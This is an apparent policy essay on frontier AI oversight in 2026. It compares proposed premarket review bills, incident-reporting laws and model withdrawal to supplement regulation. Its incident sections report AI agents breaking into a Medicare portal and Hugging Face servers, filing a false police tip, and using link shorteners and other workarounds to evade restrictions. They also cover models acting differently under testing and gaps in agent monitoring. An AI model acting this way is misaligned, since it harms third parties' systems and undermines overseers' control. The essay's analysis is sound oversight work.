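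Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That seems right, but regulators would still need a way to handle a dangerous model that arrives before the tests improve. The drug comparison works best for narrow dangers that experts can define in advance. Testers can check much more easily whether a model gives useful help with making a known poison than whether it is safe in general.

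### What the government already does

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had revised the agreements they signed in 2024, according to the blogger stephenvantran (2026) in *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*. So the government had arranged to test models from the main American developers without any law requiring it.

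On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). At least on paper, the administration had decided against Hassett's idea of requiring proof of safety. It drew up a testing framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the reviews are.

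Other measures put more pressure on companies. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. If this is correct, the requirement was binding, but only for exports, not for release within the United States. In the first week of December a White House task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, although Congress had passed no law requiring them to.

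| Measure | Formal status | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Voluntary | The companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government |
| June executive order | Voluntary for companies | The same |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Binding, for exports | Export law |
| Task force's deadline for auditors | No federal statute behind it | Whatever else the government can do to a company that refuses |

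A company with large government contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Castro had already suggested in May that the administration might impose conditions through contracts instead of regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

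If they are right, the United States already has a kind of premarket review, without the usual protections. A licensing law would let a company point to a published standard and appeal to a court, while a company under an informal system may not know the standard. Opponents of approval who worry about political misuse therefore have some reason to prefer a clear law to the current system, even if they would rather have neither.

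CAISI's capacity matters whichever system Congress chooses. A draft bill from June, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If CAISI received all of that and tested 20 models a year, it could spend $5 million on each. By comparison, the FDA had about $340 for each supplement on sale in 2012. Testing a frontier model is far harder than testing a capsule, and Congress often authorises money that it never provides. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the number of products to test is much less of an obstacle than for supplements.

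### OpenAI's proposal for a test without a veto

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By June 2026 it wanted a milder rule. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff, the most capable models should have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and how it had responded.

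CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty.

This closely resembles the US rule for new supplement ingredients, which lets a firm start selling if the FDA doesn't reply in time. Even an FDA objection doesn't stop sales by itself, as happened with the memory pill Prevagen.

OpenAI's version would probably work better than that. A bank choosing an AI model might well read a government evaluation, whereas few people who buy memory pills look up FDA letters. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model without one would lose some customers. And it proposes regular assessments by outside organisations, partly because tests triggered by a release may not show how capabilities change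 between releases.

The deadline is a bigger weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Congress could weaken it by cutting the centre's budget, without repealing anything. A better rule might let CAISI extend the deadline once if it found a specific danger. That would limit the delay without rewarding a company whose model was difficult to test.

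OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the final decision on release. But publishing test results without giving reviewers a veto would still provide the public with much of the information that an approval process produces, while avoiding some of the political risk. It would be least useful in the rare but most important case, when a test finds a severe danger and the company releases the model anyway.

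OpenAI later supported a bill that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's position also stopped short of requiring approval before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

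### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills

Before the events of 2026, some members of Congress already wanted compulsory tests. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers of models above a certain size to take part in federal testing before deployment or face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

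By early December there were three more detailed proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing and when.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody in government | The most capable frontier models |
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers, who assess the developer's safety work | The commerce secretary, by temporary emergency order | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; only the largest developers need a verifier (July text) |
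| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government, because a release needs its approval | Advanced AI models |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally |

The FRONTIER Act is the furthest from drug approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original version, dated July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including later retraining, took more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) calculations. A developer needs a private verifier only if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, so a company that spent $9 billion wouldn't need one, even if its model were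 equally dangerous.

The July text lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will soon pass 10²⁶ operations. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and officials couldn't lower the thresholds to cover those models. A company can't declare itself exempt, however, the way supplement firms did with new ingredients.

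The verifier judges whether, with the developer's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA eventually used a similar comparison to ban ephedra. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm to thousands of people one at a time, such as a dangerous diet pill might cause, could therefore fall outside the definition.

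A developer doesn't need the verifier's permission to release a model. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

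These limits address much of Castro's concern about political misuse. They also leave the burden of proof with the government, as the 1994 Act does for supplements. That burden should be easier to meet than it was for ephedra, because the secretary can act on a preliminary finding and a verifier will already have had access to the company's records. Even so, proving that a disaster is imminent could be very hard.

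Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, and Hashim and colleagues say it still has no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer. Targeted News Service carried his announcement on 3 December. The bill would create a full licensing system for advanced models, with private organisations doing the verification. It is the closest of the three to drug approval, and Castro's objection applies most strongly to it, since an official could harm a company just by being slow.

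The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, said companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government staff would test them before a company released them or used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. Most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

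Private verifiers and government testers each have drawbacks. A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lenient one, just as a food company can pay experts who are likely to call its ingredient safe. FRONTIER has conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent this, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it has assessed turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees, but they work for politicians who may want to hurry or stop a release.

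ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should review models at first, because no private market for this work exists yet, and could gradually hand the work over later. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster as well as more independent. Government testing seems the better starting point for so few companies, provided the testers can publish their findings and a court can review a decision to block a release.

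### What tests before release catch and miss

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

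This is good evidence that tests before release can find serious problems, and that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of them. The delay seems to have been modest, since Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the case doesn't settle whether the government needs a veto, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A company closer to bankruptcy, or further behind its rivals, might have decided differently.

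We also can't tell from one shelved model how many dangerous ones pass. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting an earlier Obernolte and Trahan bill, concedes that testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". The article sees this as a reason to use private verifiers, who it says could develop new tests quickly. It is an equally good reason to doubt any safety certificate, whether from a private verifier or the government.

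Part of the problem is that tests before release, like the ephedra trials, are too small to rule out rare harms. If a model does nothing dangerous in 30,000 typical tasks, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it does something dangerous in fewer than about one task in 10,000. If the public then gives it 100 million tasks a day, a rate just below that would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous actions every day. Testers can find more problems by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but millions of users will think of things that a few hundred testers didn't.

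Unlike a supplement, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Good results would then show only how it behaves during tests. Testers can make their tests more like ordinary use, but they can't easily prove that the model didn't detect them.

The product can change after the test too. A developer might let customers retrain the model, or give it access to email and bank accounts. In its blueprint, OpenAI sensibly asks evaluators to examine the whole system, including its safeguards, and calls for rules on when a new version needs another test. FRONTIER would require officials to define which changes are large enough to count. If the threshold is too low, every minor update could mean more paperwork, but if it is too high, a company could get a cautious version through and add the risky features later.

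Finally, a check before release comes too late for harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE bill, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A drug company can keep an unapproved pill locked away while it studies the side effects, but an AI developer has to run a model to test it, and a capable model with internet access can do damage during the test.

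## AI incidents of 2026 and the laws that require reports

In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their own models broke into other organisations' computers or used websites in unauthorised ways. The best-documented cases happened during training, testing or internal work, so customers weren't involved.

AI companies have a large advantage over the FDA because they can record what a hosted model does and don't have to wait for someone to report harm. But someone at the company still has to search the records, recognise what happened and tell the people affected. This took nearly three months when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

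### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. This one was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was researching medical spending and first tried to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal.

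Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
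| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The government's disclosure is in the news | 97 |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The direct harm therefore seems to have been slight, though a similar break-in on a server with patient records would have been far more serious.

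Services Australia apparently didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had started the review because in July another group of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without the review, quite possibly nobody would have found out about the Medicare break-in.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its reason for waiting was reasonable, but the portal still had the flaw when Services Australia checked it on 15 September, so anyone else who found the flaw in the month after OpenAI knew about it could have used it.

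The email also went to the wrong inbox, one meant for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that staff had seen the matter as technical and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties" (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He accepted that telling government officials directly would have been better.

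Australia caused some of the later delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia didn't ask the company for details until 22 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Kwon said the company would now report such incidents immediately.

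### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. The model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a murder listed there.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

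Ordinary spam filtering seems to have prevented any harm. Even a detective who had read the tip would have had no obvious way to tell that it came from an AI test rather than a prankster. Only Anthropic had the records to connect it with Claude, so a system that relied on reports from the people affected would almost certainly have missed it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police objected to the delay as well as the tip.

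Anthropic published a wider report on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages Claude could fetch.

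Some cases involved American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how minor the cases were.

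### How other incidents came to light

| Incident | Who noticed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | OpenAI staff | Reuters reported it in September |
| UK government test of Claude Mythos 5 | The government testers | They published a report on 4 August |
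| Four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic, by searching its records | Anthropic reported three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September |

AI agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face announced the attack three days before an alert at OpenAI led to the agents responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the alert came on 19 July and OpenAI linked the agents to the attack the next day.

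OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related outage in July didn't realise what this meant. Much the same thing happened in Hawaii, where doctors' early suspicions about supplements stayed in patients' files.

The wiki case reflects worse on OpenAI. Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, similar to cases it had already shared (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). That explanation may be sincere, but a company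 has less reason to disclose an incident quickly if it classifies it as a research matter rather than a security one.

OpenAI then published six cases on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, around the time of the Medicare breach. The last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical", but didn't find or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

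OpenAI disclosed far more than Metabolife, which kept thousands of complaints about ephedra to itself. But OpenAI began disclosing regularly only after a news agency had exposed a case it hadn't announced.

### How well companies can search their own records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the clearest account of a search for incidents. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

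That scan left out some transcripts it should have included. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

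No supplement regulator has been able to run a search like this. If the FDA could have searched a record of what happened to everyone who took ephedra, it wouldn't have needed to argue about capture rates. However, a search finds only what the searchers look for. The September search was for unauthorised break-ins, and the false murder tip from July, which didn't involve one, came out a month later. The wider search found the same four incidents, but this is limited reassurance because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

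The records also provide a denominator, but it's easy to choose one that makes the risk look small. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in the original 141,000 is one in 47,000. The smaller group is a better guide to the risk when Claude does cybersecurity work with internet access, because Claude had no chance to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts.

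The rate was much higher in a British government test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it is high enough to take seriously.

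Companies also monitor their agents while the agents work, which could let them stop an incident instead of only documenting it. In October, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for the companies that sign it, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

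| | US supplements (2006 Act) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a serious adverse event, whatever the cause | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 business days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
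| Recipient | The FDA | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Penalty | Court action by the government | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | December 2007 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

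California's trigger is much narrower than the one for supplements. A supplement firm must report if a single customer says that they went to hospital. A critical safety incident in California is one of the following:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
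- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's shorter deadline is one of the main differences that remained after the governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The new office can also accept federal rules in place of the state's own reporting rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The figures for New York's fines come from Braidwood, who runs a company that sells AI governance services.

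The European definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, which is close to the rule for supplements.

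Only the European fine is likely to worry a large developer. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the European fine of 3 per cent would be $150 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Bad publicity may matter more than either fine, but only if the public finds out.

### What the public can see

Anyone can download the FDA's raw reports about supplements, but *SB 53* exempts AI incident reports from California's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). European regulators must also protect confidential information and don't have to publish their reports. In New York, public access may depend partly on rules that the new office hasn't written yet.

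Keeping these reports secret has some justification. A report may describe an unfixed security flaw, and a company may write more frankly if competitors can't read it. But secrecy also prevents researchers outside government from looking for patterns in the reports, which doctors and academics have done with reports about supplements.

The reports may not contain much. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Supplement firms must send the FDA more than this, yet its staff usually had too little information to judge the cause. OpenAI's voluntary account of the Hugging Face attack is far more useful than a short statement would be.

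California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on AI incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will be anonymized (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The companies have published accounts of dozens of incidents, but the report could well show very few or none, mostly because of how the law defines a critical safety incident.

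### Did any law require the disclosures?

None of these reporting laws seems to have covered the Medicare breach or the false tip. Neither incident hurt anyone, so neither met California's threshold. New York's law wasn't in force, and both incidents happened outside the European Union. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, so the Medicare agent might have fallen outside the Act even if it had broken into a portal in the EU.

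Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Other Australian laws may have applied, and the government is investigating the breach. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies calling for regulation may not "know the extent to which they are regulated already", and pointed to cybersecurity rules in particular. Under the AI reporting laws, though, OpenAI and Anthropic's disclosures of these incidents were voluntary.

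It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got around OpenAI's controls on a large scale, which might fit California's rule about deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents exploited software flaws and didn't deceive anyone, or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

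Suppose the deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had documented it.

| Rule | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | 15 August |
| The EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| California's 15 days | 27 August |
| The supplement rule's 15 business days | 2 September |
| OpenAI's actual email | 10 September |

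Any of these deadlines would have led to a faster report, but none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the final law counts from when the developer discovers it. That is fair to a company that couldn't have known sooner, though it also lets a company avoid reporting by not searching its records. Supplement firms can't avoid their duty as easily, because customers phone them about problems.

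Reporting to California's emergency office wouldn't by itself have alerted Services Australia to the flaw in its portal. The most useful addition to these laws might be a requirement that a company tell a system's owner within a few days of learning that a model has broken into the system. This would take the company little work, because it could send a short warning first and the full account later. It would also have given Services Australia several more weeks to fix the portal.

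There is a good argument against lowering the threshold for reports to the government. Companies run models billions of times, and an office that received a report every time Claude used a link shortener might miss something important. If each discovery could also lead to a fine, companies might search less thoroughly.

The 2006 Act requires supplement firms to keep records of milder complaints for inspectors, but not to submit them. SB 53 doesn't appear to have an equivalent for lesser AI incidents, although large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If developers had to keep records of unauthorised actions and let officials inspect them, the state could check for patterns without receiving more reports than it could handle. Officials would need the skills to understand the records, and it isn't clear that an emergency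 management office has those skills.

### Outside assessors with staff-like access

Some outside assessors can now examine records like these under agreements with the companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

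An assessor inside the company can read internal discussions as well as the finished report. They could ask why the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May didn't alert the managers who needed to know. They can also disagree with the company about how serious an incident is. OpenAI decided that the wiki episode resembled cases it had already shared. An outsider who knew about it at the time might have objected before Reuters did.

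The prospect of an outside check can also make a company investigate more thoroughly. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing files for METR, and those transcripts led it to discover its fourth break-in. It might have found the transcripts eventually, but the break-in had already gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 13 working years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first pass flagged. They will have to rely on automated searches, probably including some that use the company's own models. It may be more useful for them to check how those searches work and follow up the strangest results.

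The assessors also can't publish everything they learn. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Some of these restrictions are necessary, because if an assessor had published the details of the Medicare flaw in August, criminals could have used it before Services Australia fixed it. But a company could also call something confidential because it's embarrassing, and readers can't check whether a removed passage was really confidential. It would help if each report stated how much the company had removed and how long it had asked the assessor to wait.

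Outside investigators have published under other arrangements. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, released their report on the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute published its report on Claude Mythos 5 about 11 weeks before Anthropic released its own assessment of the model's behaviour. Because the institute is part of a government, a company would find it awkward to deny it access for publishing something unwelcome.

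Private assessors are more exposed because they need the company's permission to do their work. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the California law protects certain employees who report dangers, but gives evaluation organisations no protection from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. An assessor who publishes harsh findings could therefore lose access when the agreement ends. A state could reduce that risk by requiring large developers to have an outside assessor and to explain any dismissal to a regulator.

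## Withdrawing an AI model after release

Reports and outside assessors can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone then has to stop people from using it. Supplement regulators often struggled to get dangerous products off the market, and some recalled products were still on sale months later.

The provider of a hosted model can immediately cut off all users because every request goes through its computers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't disable the copies people have downloaded.

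### What a provider can do to a hosted model

| Action | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limits who can use the model, or for what | In June 2026 Anthropic restored its Mythos 5 model first for organisations the US government had approved |
| Patch | Adds or changes safeguards | Anthropic added safeguards before Fable 5, the public version of that model, came back |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier version | OpenAI undid an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 |
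| Stop | Refuses every request | Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 |

Rolling back a model helps only to the extent that the earlier version was better. The GPT-4o update had made the model so flattering that it more or less agreed when a user asked whether they were one of the smartest and kindest people ever to live. OpenAI restored an earlier version, but that version was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

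### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported that the company had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws, but was now confident in its new safeguards.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short request about once a minute. The model stopped answering him at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order. A supplement recall can't remove a product from every customer's home that quickly.

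CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the export order didn't require a general shutdown. But it covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company presumably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but the government's letter contained no details to compare with the company's account.

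The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*) and agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). We can't tell from this whether there was a serious problem or, if there was, whether the new safeguards fixed it. Either way, no customer could keep using the old version.

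Even a complete withdrawal affects only future use. If an attacker used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a hospital's software on 10 June, the attacker would still have known about the flaw after the model was turned off two days later.

### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has a system for stopping its own research jobs much faster than that. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and output also stops if Control Room itself fails. The system was one of the precautions the company set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

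Control Room governs training, testing and other research inside the company, not the models that customers use. We therefore can't infer from the 35-second figure how fast OpenAI could withdraw a public model, let alone how fast it would choose to.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to act. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a company needs hours to stop a research job, it may well take longer to withdraw a product that millions of people pay for.

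### Why a company might hesitate

A business that has built a product on one model can't always switch to another immediately, because the replacement may behave differently and need testing. OpenAI therefore usually gives notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that developers were told on 3 June 2026 that Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, would shut down 180 days later, on 30 November. Large customers can also keep some older models for a transition period. These delays help customers when a product is merely out of date, but a developer might have to withdraw a dangerous model the same day.

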